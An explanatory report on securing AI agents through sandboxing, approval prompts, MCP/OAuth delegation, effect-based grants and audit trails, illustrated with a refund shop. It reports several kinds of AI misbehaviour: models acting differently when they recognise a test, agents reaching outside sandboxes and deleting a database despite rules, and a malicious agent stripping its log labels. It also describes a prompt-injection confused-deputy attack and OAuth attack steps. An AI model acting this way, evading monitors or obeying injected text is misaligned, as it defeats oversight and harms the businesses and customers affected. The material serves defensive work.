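A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. In a separate audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for the same situation in real work.

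Some remedies Anthropic tested are easy to apply. One was to tell the model what kind of sandbox it was in and what it could access, and to instruct it to stop and report any missing permission. With this change, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often, and the rate for the newest models fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting faults and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, five models had no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%.

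The shop could add similar instructions in a few minutes, telling the refund agent to pass a case to a clerk when a credential fails. But the PocketOS agent deleted a database despite written rules, and Anthropic warns that these measures do not replace fixing the sandbox.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of these requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 93% of requests if that many were acceptable. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the share of harmful requests that people approved, which would be a better measure of their care. However, Anthropic says that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and that this approval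 fatigue appeared within weeks.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of approval prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits run without one. The main reason to want fewer prompts is so that people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic does not report whether they did.

Experienced users of Claude Code let actions run without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch for signs that the work is going wrong instead of judging each step. This approach suits slow, reversible work such as editing code, but it would not have been fast enough to save PocketOS's database.

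### Rare errors and automatic consent

Supporters of human approval can point out that asking a single question first might have prevented the damage in many of the deletions that Cyera collected. A person may also know something that the rules don't cover. For example, a clerk might remember that a customer phoned yesterday about an expired card and recognize that a refund to a new card is legitimate.

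The argument against requiring human approval is that a prompt is useful only if the person reads it. If one refund in 200 is wrong, as assumed earlier, a clerk who reviews them all would see 199 correct ones for each wrong one. Clicking "approve" soon becomes a habit, and the log then records human approval of actions that nobody checked. Grigorev approved the command that wiped the course platform's infrastructure.

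The person approving a request also needs the skill to judge it. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to understand shell commands, but not the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval. A support clerk can judge whether a $400 refund makes sense, but probably not whether a program for processing spreadsheets is safe. The program should therefore run in a sandbox, and the clerk should be asked to approve only the refund.

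The two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns a few high-stakes actions and the second concerns a constant stream of ordinary ones. AWS presents Greenlight's mathematically checked rules as another way to reduce reliance on approval. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of those that go further than the user wanted. If ten of an agent's 1,000 commands went too far, auto mode would stop about eight of them, along with four harmless ones. That is useful for routine commands, but auto mode misses too much to be the only safeguard on an irreversible payment. Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

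### Which refund actions need approval

The shop can decide by comparing what a prompt costs with the loss it is likely to prevent. A prompt is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions that the clerk catches, *L* is the loss that the shop could not reverse, and *k* is the cost of the prompt.

Suppose that a prompt takes two minutes of a clerk's time, which costs $1, and that an attentive clerk catches 80% of wrong refunds. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong, a prompt pays for itself when *L* is above $250:

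1 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = $250

For the $38 kettle, the prompt would prevent an average loss of only 15 cents. If the shop also counts the customer's wait against the prompt, the threshold rises further.

If the clerk has to review every refund and approval fatigue reduces the share of wrong ones caught to 20%, the threshold rises to $1,000. That is above the agent's $500 limit, so no prompt would be worth its cost. Asking about small refunds could therefore make the clerk too inattentive for reviews of large ones to be worthwhile.

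The chance of an error also differs between actions. A refund is more likely to be fraudulent or caused by prompt injection if it goes to a card the customer did not use for the order. If 5% of such refunds were wrong, the threshold would fall to $25, so even the $38 refund would need approval.

| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Can the shop reverse it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an order as returned | Small | Yes | No prompt |
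| Refund $38 to the original card | $38 | Only if the recipient returns the money | No prompt |
| Refund $400 to the original card | $400 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Prompt |
| Refund $38 to a new card | $38 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Prompt |
| Send order details to another person | The customer's privacy | No | Block |
| Delete an order | The order record | Only from a backup | Block |

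The last two actions are never part of the agent's job, so the shop should forbid them rather than ask for approval, which a tired clerk might give. Reading an order doesn't need approval as long as the gateway limits the agent to the signed-in customer's orders.

If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a week, with 30 above $250 and ten to new cards, a clerk would see at most 40 approval prompts. Reviewing them would take up to 80 minutes, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000 refunds. The $250 threshold should apply to the total for each order and session, so that an attacker can't avoid approval by splitting a $400 refund into two of $200.

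The shop's own software should fill in the approval prompt with the amount, the order price and whether the card matches the order. The agent's explanation is less reliable, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it write a persuasive one. If the prompt shows a $400 refund on a $38 order, the clerk can refuse it without reading the explanation.

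## Passing authority between agents and tools

A clerk who approves a $400 refund to a particular card is approving one payment. When the refund agent hands the job to another agent, the approval protects the shop only if it still specifies the amount and the card. These details can easily get lost, because each program in the chain may check a broader permission than the one before.

### How a restriction gets lost

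Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to send a summary of the week's refunds to Alice in accounts. The refund agent writes the summary and asks the shop's mail agent to send it. The mail agent then calls an outside company's tool over MCP.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, a paper from November, use a similar request to show how the restriction disappears:

| Stage | Authority at this stage | What has been lost |
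|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | "Send this summary to Alice" | Nothing |
| The mail agent's credential | "May send mail" | The document and the recipient |
| The outside tool's check | "This token is valid" | Any link to the manager's task |

Both checks pass, but neither would stop the mail agent from sending the summary to a competitor or sending Alice the whole customer list. The refund agent's message probably still contains the words "to Alice", but only the mail agent's model reads them. No software outside the model compares the recipient with the manager's request.

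Testing each program separately would miss this, since each one does what its designers intended. The shop could add a gateway rule that limits the mail tool to company addresses. That would keep the summary from competitors, but it would also stop the agent from writing to customers, and the summary could still go to an employee other than Alice.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can exploit such a gap by turning the mail agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Suppose Ben, a customer, has no access to the shop's mail system. He sends the refund agent a complaint with a hidden instruction to copy the weekly summary to his address. If the refund agent includes that instruction in its request to the mail agent, the mail agent uses its own valid token to send Ben the summary. The mail tool allows this because it checks only whether the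 mail agent may send mail.

Shparaga and Hasson had to change an agent's code to get its access, but Ben can do it with text alone. Each additional agent in a chain is another program that Ben might trick, and later agents have less information about who started the job.

MCP servers can become confused deputies even without a language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on servers that connect many users to another service under one shared client ID, the name by which that service recognizes the server. At the shop, it could work like this:

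1. A clerk connects to the mail provider through the outside company's MCP server and approves the access. The provider stores a cookie in the clerk's browser as a record of the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new program with the MCP server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the clerk a link that starts the approval process for the new program.
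4. The mail provider finds the cookie, recognizes the shared client ID and skips the consent screen.
5. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then reach the clerk's mail.

The clerk approved one program, but the cookie covers every program that uses the server. The MCP server can fix this by getting the clerk's consent for each program separately before contacting the mail provider. Its consent page has to show the program's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result.

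### OAuth in the current MCP specification

Authorization is still optional in the current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers that agents reach over the web should use OAuth if they support authorization. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer should instead take credentials from their environment.

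OAuth involves three programs here. The MCP client connects the agent to a tool, the MCP server provides the tool, and the authorization server issues tokens. The mail agent would get access as follows:

1. Its client calls the mail server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find details of the authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where it publishes a description of itself.
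3. The client opens a browser window, where a user signs in and approves the access. With this request, the client sends a value calculated from a one-time secret.
4. The authorization server returns a code. The client exchanges the code for a token by revealing the secret, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. OAuth calls this method PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the mail server checks it each time.

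Both when the client asks for approval and when it asks for the token, it must include a `resource` field naming the MCP server it wants to use. The authorization server can then record that server as the token's audience, the service for which the token is valid.

Suppose the shop's courier and its mail company both offer MCP servers that trust the same authorization server. If tokens had no audience, a dishonest courier could present the token it receives from the agent to the mail server. The token would be genuine and unexpired, so the courier could read or send the shop's mail if the scope allowed it. If the token names the courier as its audience, the mail server must reject it. This protection works only if the authorization server supports it, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges.

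MCP also forbids a server from passing the token it receives to another service. If the mail server needs to call an address book, it must get a separate token. Otherwise, the address book's logs could show the wrong caller, and the agent's client could use the same token to call the address book directly, bypassing the mail server's limits.

These rules still don't preserve the manager's restriction. The token's audience identifies the mail server and its scope may specify sending mail, but neither identifies Alice. Scopes can also accumulate. If the mail agent needs another permission partway through a job, its client should request a new token that covers both the new scope and those it requested earlier. The agent then keeps the permissions it still needs, but also those it no longer needs.

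### Authentication on 7,973 live servers

Many servers do not follow the specification. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They manually checked 100 of these and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

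| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who found one of the 3,233 servers without authentication could call its tools. But most of those the team inspected were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% does not measure how many servers leak customer records. One server, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 records from the company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

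The sample also leaves out servers on private networks, where a careful shop would keep its refund tools.

*Exposed by Design* (August 2026) found that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The 380 include servers with fixed tokens or keys, so the comparable share in the study by Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. In a pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run shell commands without a credential.

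Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers implemented OAuth. They started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself without the owner's help. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 573 they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally. All 119 remaining servers had at least one flaw.

The 119 servers are 5% of the OAuth servers found and are not a random sample, so the results may not hold for other OAuth servers on MCP. The team selected servers with dynamic registration, and the most common flaw was in that feature. On 114 of the 119, an anonymous program could register any return address. An attacker could then send a victim a link and receive the authorization code if the victim approved the request. The researchers did not take over any real user's account.

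Two other common flaws don't depend on dynamic registration. On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form, and 72 did not show users where the result of their approval would go. The study reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

Passing authority to another service added problems. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected users to another service, and 18 had flaws in that second step. Seven of them stored the return address in a value that an attacker could change without detection.

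The team published its results in May, two months before the current specification came out. The specification deprecates dynamic registration, meaning that developers should stop using it, and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems. The shop can ask its mail company whether anonymous programs can still register any address and whether the authorization server rejects requests without PKCE.

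### Authority as a set of effects

Even a flawless OAuth server would issue the mail agent a token for sending mail, not for sending one summary to Alice. Wei and Xiong propose to close this gap by expressing authority as the effects an agent may cause. An effect combines an action with the thing it acts on and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. The manager's permission would include:

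`disclose(refund summary → Alice)`

Before the work starts, a trusted service issues a signed grant that allows such effects only for one task. The grant can also set an expiry time, require approval or limit how many times agents may pass it on.

Each tool has a signed effect contract, which lists everything that a call with particular inputs could cause. If *C* is the set of effects in the grant and κ(*c*) is the set in the contract for call *c*, the checkpoint allows the call only if

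κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*

meaning that every possible effect of the call is in the grant. An email of the summary to Alice passes. An email to Ben fails, whatever text persuaded the agent to try it. If the mail company's contract lists only a general ability to send mail, the checkpoint refuses the email to Alice too, because the manager did not grant that general ability. The summary stays safe, but the job doesn't get done.

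At each handover, the new grant can remove effects and add conditions, but it cannot do the reverse. For example:

| Holder | Permitted effects |
|---|---|
| Refund agent | Read this week's refunds, read the summary, and disclose the summary to Alice |
| Mail agent | Disclose the summary to Alice |
| Reviewing agent | Read the summary |

Cryptography can enforce this narrowing. Each credential has a tag, and each new restriction produces a new one:

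new tag = HMAC(old tag, restriction)

HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mail agent receives only the new tag, so it can add restrictions but cannot remove existing ones.

The manager still has to write a narrow grant. If the grant permits sending the summary to either Alice or Bob, a prompt injection can make the agent choose Bob. Wei and Xiong prove only that the text an agent reads cannot extend what the grant allows.

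### Two agents and one purchase

Even with narrower grants, agents can together exceed what was authorized. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will buy two. Suppose a customer wants a replacement for the cracked kettle, and the manager permits one purchase. If the refund agent asks two purchasing agents to try different suppliers and lets each buy one kettle, the shop ends up with two kettles, though neither agent exceeds its own limit.

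The proposed remedy is a shared ledger. Before buying anything, an agent must reserve the purchase from the task's budget, which here is one:

| Event | Reserved | Bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to buy a kettle | 1 | 0 | Allow |
| Agent B asks to buy a kettle | 1 | 0 | Deny, because the total would be 2 |
| Agent A's purchase goes through | 0 | 1 | Budget used |
| Agent B asks again | 0 | 1 | Deny |

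At every point, the ledger keeps to this rule:

reserved + bought ≤ budget

The budget check and the reservation have to happen in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both check while the total was still zero, and then both buy. Like a refund, each purchase also needs a unique number that the agent reuses in any retry.

If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether Agent A's order went through, the ledger records the kettle as bought until the supplier confirms the outcome. This prevents a second purchase, but if the first order failed, the customer has to wait longer for one.

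A budget for each task also doesn't limit the total across tasks, much as Dogwood's budgets don't limit the total across sessions. Someone could split a large job into many small ones, each with a new budget. Wei and Xiong therefore add a limit for each person or organization across all tasks. With a limit of $50, a person could start ten $5 tasks, but the system would refuse the eleventh.

### What the proofs assume

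Wei and Xiong prove five results, each of which depends on certain assumptions:

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Passing authority on cannot widen it | Signed grants and contracts are genuine, and every action goes through a checkpoint |
| Text an agent reads cannot widen its authority | Signed grants and contracts are genuine, and every action goes through a checkpoint |
| Everything that happens is within the grant | The same, and the effect contracts are accurate |
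| Agents together cannot exceed a shared budget | The ledger checks and reserves in one step, refuses purchases when it is unavailable, and can identify retries or find out what happened |
| Restrictions survive a chain of checkpoints | Every action goes through a checkpoint, contracts are accurate, and the restrictions keep their meaning between systems |

Accurate contracts are the hardest to guarantee. The outside mail company might secretly keep a copy of every message while its contract lists only the disclosure to Alice. The checkpoint would then allow the call, and the shop would not know about the copy. Wei and Xiong suggest building contracts from the supplier's descriptions, analysis of its code and its observed behavior, but acknowledge that this does not prove a contract correct.

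The last result also requires protocols that can carry the restrictions. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has standard fields for them. A shop could add its own fields between two programs it controls, but an outside company's server might ignore them.

Nobody has measured the complete model in deployment. Wei and Xiong provide data formats, six proposed measures and six test tasks, but no results from running agents. They also don't estimate the cost of the grant service, ledger and contracts. For a shop with three tools, setting these up could cost more than the mistakes they prevent. A limit in the payment tool and a rule on mail recipients would be a cheaper start.

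### What A2A proves about another agent

Google announced A2A (Agent2Agent) in 2025, and version 1.0.0 followed on March 12, 2026. In August, the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP. Suppose a parcel is lost and the refund agent uses A2A to request compensation from the courier's claims agent. The claims agent can identify itself with a signed card. If the refund agent trusts the signing key, it can detect a card that an impostor has forged or altered.

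According to Wei and Xiong, the card establishes who the other agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that agent receives. It cannot specify that the courier's agent may use the customer's address only for this claim, or that the agent must not pass the address to a subcontractor. A valid card also doesn't show that the agent behind it is free of prompt injection.

An extension called cA2A adds a record of each step and credentials that become narrower at each handover. Wei and Xiong report that its developers tested the narrowing on 5,400 generated chains, and that checking a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover. So speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Agents from different companies also need a common vocabulary for what they are restricting. cA2A doesn't link its credentials to the state of a task, so it would not by itself stop two agents from each buying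 a kettle when only one is needed.

### NIST and NSA publications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE could apply to agents. The draft consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

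The project would start with agents inside companies, where owners have more control, and would not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help when the refund agent hands over to the mail agent, but probably not when a customer's own agent contacts the shop to demand a refund.

The formal comment period ended on April 2. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page that uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", still described the project as potential. By then, the center had released a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis. This work has not yet produced a finished practice guide for companies.

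The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives more specific advice in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet released on May 20. The sheet warns that many MCP systems omit authentication, and that many of the others don't distinguish between permissions such as reading and deleting. In one of its examples, users gave MCP tools for GitHub broad access to their accounts. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private code and publish it in a public repository.

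The NSA also warns that a server can change after a user has approved it. In a demonstration with WhatsApp, a malicious MCP server first showed a harmless tool description, then replaced it with one that made the user's software reveal messages from a separate, trusted server. The shop should therefore require a new review whenever a tool's description or behavior changes. In Wei and Xiong's model, a contract covers only one version of a service, so an announced new version would have no access until someone signed a new contract.

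The information sheet predates the July specification and cites the November 2025 version. Some of its criticisms still apply, since authorization in MCP remains optional and short-lived tokens are recommended but not required. The NSA advises companies to separate tools that handle sensitive data, restrict outgoing connections, and sign important messages with an expiry time. It also advises them to scan their own networks regularly for MCP servers without authentication. Such a scan could have found the exposed customer database before outsiders did.

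## Audit trails that separate the agent from the person

When one agent hands work to another, the audit trail has to show who started the job and which program carried it out. Even with a single agent, it can be hard to tell the person from the program. Suppose Maya, an engineer at the refund shop, has a laptop coding agent that uses Maya's AWS role. If the agent deletes a storage bucket, the entry in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, shows only Maya's role and looks the same as if Maya had typed the command.

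On December 1, 2026, Steele published a three-part remedy: detect the agent, have a trusted service attest to the result, and record that result in CloudTrail.

### Getting the agent's name into CloudTrail

A program on Maya's laptop can often tell that an agent started it. Programs inherit environment variables, which are named values, from whatever launched them, and coding agents put their session numbers there. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and another coding agent, Amp, sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. At the shop, Steele's method would work like this:

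1. The agent runs an AWS command, and AWS's command-line software asks a small program for credentials.
2. That program looks for the variables and sends what it finds to the shop's identity provider, the service that vouches for the shop's users.
3. The identity provider checks that the message came from the genuine program.
4. It issues a signed token that names Maya, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop.
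5. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and copies the names into CloudTrail.

The third step stops an agent from replacing the checking program with one that always reports a human. It relies on App Attest, a feature of Apple's macOS 27 that lets a server verify that a request came from an unaltered copy of a particular application. The checking program also ties the credentials it stores to the result of its check, so an agent should not be able to pick up credentials that Maya obtained by hand.

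The last step uses trusted identity propagation, which passes information about the person behind a request from one AWS service to another. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* explains that services can use this information to decide on access and administrators can use it to see who read which data. AWS once had a separate version for logging alone, but its *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* now recommends a single version for both access decisions and logging.

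The sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* has a user's ID under `onBehalfOf`. Shortly before Steele's post, AWS extended the feature to let a company's own identity provider add further details. Steele's sample has the user under `onBehalfOf`, and the agent, its session and the laptop's serial number under `transactionContext`.

An AI wrote the demonstration code, and Steele has not reviewed it closely. The sample entry also comes from a harmless call that only looks up which AWS identity is in use. Before relying on such a tool, the shop should have an agent delete a test bucket and check that the agent's name appears in CloudTrail.

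### Requests without an agent's label

App Attest proves that the credential program is genuine, but the program can report only the labels it finds. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start a command with an empty environment and detach the command from the process that launched it.

Labels can also disappear by accident. If the agent schedules a job to run overnight, the computer's scheduler starts it without the agent's variables. A program in a container receives only the variables that someone passes to it. An agent that finds a key in a file, as PocketOS's did, doesn't use the credential program.

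A person could also fake a label. Maya could set the variable by hand, delete the bucket and blame an agent. Steele's log entries include a field for the kind of evidence. In the sample, the field is `env`, for environment variables, so an investigator would know to check whether the named session contains the command.

A label with a matching session is good evidence that an agent acted, but a missing label is only weak evidence that a person did. This matters if an organization also uses labels to control access. Steele notes that an IAM policy could let a person read certain files but refuse an agent working for that person. An agent that lost its label would then be able to read those files. It would be safer to require proof that a person is present, such as a fingerprint on Apple's Touch ID, before issuing credentials for sensitive roles. Steele mentions Touch ID as a possible addition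 but presents the labels mainly as an aid to running systems.

### When the log names the agent but not the person

Logs for cloud agents often show the agent's role but not the person who made the request. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes tools behind AgentCore Gateway that all run under one shared role. By default, the gateway does not pass the user's identity to the tool, so CloudTrail might show only that `lambda-service-role` listed some buckets. If ten clerks use the refund agent, the order database's log could show the same role for all of them.

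The gateway's own log can fill this gap. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* shows a sample entry for a successful tool call. Its main identity field contains only "anonymous". The caller's ID appears further down, among details from the caller's token, so someone who searched only the main field would miss it. The entry also lists the IDs of the requests that the gateway sent on, which an investigator can use to find the matching entry from the service that did the work.

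WorkSpaces for AI agents, an AWS service in which agents operate office programs on a virtual desktop, now records the names of both the agent and the employee it works for. *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, explains that an agent can now sign in on behalf of an employee and work under that employee's permissions. AWS's identity service authenticates the two separately.

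### Reconstructing the loss of a bucket

Suppose that the shop's bucket of photos of returned goods disappears on a Thursday afternoon. The shop uses Steele's method, so an investigator finds an entry like this one, shortened here:

```
eventTime       2026-12-03T14:07:31Z
eventName       DeleteBucket
bucketName      return-photos
role            engineer
onBehalfOf      maya
agent           claude-code
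agent_session   7f3c19
agent_evidence  env
```

The investigator then works backwards:

1. **Log entry.** It gives the time, the bucket, the role, the person and the agent's session.
2. **Session.** The session number leads to a saved transcript from the coding agent on Maya's laptop.
3. **Tool call.** At 14:07, the agent ran a command that emptied the bucket and then deleted it. AWS refuses to delete a bucket that still contains files, so the agent must have deleted the photos first.
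4. **Policy decision.** The command went straight to AWS, so IAM made the decision. CloudTrail shows that the request succeeded but not which rule allowed it, and the investigator has to look up the role's policies as they stood that afternoon. For a call through AgentCore Gateway, the logged policy decision would help.
5. **Text the agent had read.** Just before the command, the agent opened a file of set-up notes. The notes said that `return-photos` was a temporary bucket, which had been true two years earlier.
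6. **Person who set the task.** The session begins with a message from Maya asking the agent to clear out unused test storage.

Maya asked for something reasonable, but an old note misled the agent, and the engineers' role allowed it to delete a live bucket. The shop should correct the note and narrow the role. If it had only had an ordinary CloudTrail entry, it might have disciplined Maya for deleting the photos.

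The reconstruction depends on fields that link one record to the next:

| Record | Fields it needs | What a gap does |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud log entry | Time, action, resource, result, role, person, agent session, request number | Without the session, the investigator cannot tell Maya's commands from the agent's |
| Session | Session number, agent, model version, person who started it | Without the person, the trail stops at the agent |
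| Tool call | Session number, call number, tool, input values, time, cloud request number | Without the inputs, a $38 refund looks like a $380 one |
| Policy decision | Call number, decision, rule and its version | Without the rule, nobody knows which one to fix |
| Text the agent read | Session number, source, time, contents | Without the contents, a prompt injection looks like the model's own mistake |
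| Task | Session number, person, exact wording, any approval | Without the wording, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions |

Matching records by time is less reliable than matching them by a shared number. The clocks on the laptop and at AWS may differ, and if Maya had two agents running, both could have sent a command in the same second.

### What AWS and Google record by default

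CloudTrail is on by default. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, it keeps a free, unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events, including the creation, change and deletion of resources. The deletion of Maya's bucket would be in this record. Each search covers only one account and one region, and can filter by only one attribute besides time.

AWS's *WKLD.07* points out that these events do not include reading or writing individual files. AWS counts those actions as data events, and its *Logging data events* says that a company has to turn on logging for them and pay for it. The default log would therefore show the deletion of the bucket but not of the photos in it, and it would show nothing if an agent copied every photo without deleting any.

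Google Cloud makes a similar distinction. Its Admin Activity logs record changes to resources, and customers cannot turn them off. Its Data Access logs cover reads and writes of stored data and are off by default for most services. The main exception is BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Using Google's default role, Unit 42's test agent read every storage bucket in a project. On a customer's system, those reads would appear in the audit log only if the customer had turned on Data Access logging for storage.

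| Activity | AWS default | Google Cloud default |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a bucket | On, 90 days | On, 400 days |
| Reading or changing a file in a bucket | Off | Off |
| Full prompts and model responses | Off | Off |

Tool calls through AgentCore Gateway are also data events. According to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*, the company has to create a trail (a setting that delivers log files to a bucket), and a busy gateway can produce thousands of entries in a short time. Even with a trail, AWS replaces the tool's inputs and results with "REDACTED". The log would show that a clerk's request led to a call to the refund tool, but not the order number or the amount, so the shop's payment tool has to record those itself.

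AgentCore's traces, which show the steps of an agent's run, now require less setup. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, reports that each agent created since July 20, 2026 automatically writes its traces to its own log. Owners of older agents have to change a setting to get this.

AWS records model calls differently depending on the web address the agent uses. It logs each call to `bedrock-runtime` as a management event, free of charge. Calls to `bedrock-mantle` are data events, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, and are not logged by default. The text of prompts and responses goes into a separate log, which is off by default and covers only `bedrock-runtime`, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The owner of an agent that uses `bedrock-mantle` would therefore have to save the prompts in the agent's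 own software.

### Protecting the logs and paying for them

An agent that can edit its own logs can hide a mistake, even by accident. If Maya's agent had also cleared out old files on the laptop, it might have deleted its own session transcript. The shop should copy transcripts to a separate cloud account as the agent works. The agent's role should be able to add records there but not change or delete them.

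CloudTrail can also make tampering visible. If a company switches on file validation, AWS produces a signed digest every hour with a hash of each new log file. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Each digest also refers to the one before it, so an intruder who removed an hour of logs would leave a break in the chain. Validation does not prevent deletion, but the company can lock the storage so that nobody can delete the files before a set date.

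Someone who cannot alter old records may still be able to stop new ones from being created. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* advises companies to let only a few administrative roles change or delete the settings for prompt logging, and to send an alert whenever anyone does. Changes can be legitimate, for example when a company moves its logs, so someone has to check each alert against the planned work.

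How long to keep records depends on how late a problem can be discovered. Cardholders can often dispute a payment up to 120 days later, and by then AWS's free history has dropped the management events from the day of the payment. Google keeps Data Access logs for only 30 days unless the customer sets a longer period. The shop could keep its refund records for two years, since each one is only a few lines long.

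Logging tool calls costs the shop about half a cent a week. Its 1,000 weekly refunds, at five calls each, produce 5,000 entries, and CloudTrail has long charged ten cents per 100,000 data events. At the same price, logging an agent that reads 50 million files a day would cost $50 a day. AWS lets companies log only selected events, so the shop could record reads of customers' receipts and ignore reads of product photos.

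Prompts take up more space, because each request to a model normally repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds 4 KB of text, the requests in a session of *n* steps add up to

4 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 KB

A five-step refund produces 60 KB of log data. A 200-step coding session produces about 80 MB, only 0.8 MB of which is unique text. Saving each piece of text once would take about a hundredth of the space, but the software would also have to record the order in which the model received the pieces.

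### The privacy cost of storing prompts

An investigator would find an instruction hidden in a customer's receipt by reading the prompt log. The log also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and any key that an agent came across. A thief who could read it could get customers' details without breaking into the order database.

AWS's prompt log is also hard to limit to one agent. It covers every supported model call in the same account and region, so switching it on for the refund agent would also record calls from an agent that answers employees' questions about sick leave. The shop could avoid this by giving the refund agent its own account.

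Locked storage also creates a conflict when a customer has the right to have personal data erased, because nobody can erase a locked record. The shop can divide the record and lock only the order number, the amount, the decision and a hash of the prompt. The prompt would go into ordinary storage that few people can open, and the shop would delete it after 30 days unless someone had reported a problem. If an investigator needs the prompt within that time, they can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it. Anyone who could guess a short message could confirm the guess from its hash, so the software should add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the prompt.

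After 30 days, the shop could still show who refunded what, but it could no longer check for a prompt injection. A longer retention period would help with frauds discovered late, but it would also leave more personal data for a thief to find.

### Recorded actions and stated reasons

An investigator might also ask the agent why it deleted the bucket. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the answer would be weak evidence, because the model would write it after the event and the wording of the question could influence it. The CloudTrail entry doesn't depend on the agent's account, because it comes from AWS, which carried out the request.

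Some models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterward, but it can still leave out what influenced the model. Investigators can use it as a lead and check it against the logs. For example, if the agent wrote that it had checked that a bucket was empty, the log of data events will show whether it listed the files.

최 reports that session replay in WorkSpaces for AI agents captures the screen just before each action and turns the images into a video with an AI-written summary. The summary can help an auditor find the relevant part of the video, but the auditor should judge the action from the images.

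### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

A log can also fail while it appears to work. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant, can read and summarize a company's files, and an audit log is supposed to show which files it opened. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, a startup's chief technology officer, noticed that some of those files were missing from the log. He describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

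heise online's *AI assistant* describes how a user could ask Copilot to summarize a document without including a link to it. Copilot still read the file and gave the summary. Microsoft's system also wrote an audit event, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the event lacked the file's name. Without any hacking, an employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarize confidential plans, and the log would have shown a conversation with Copilot but no file.

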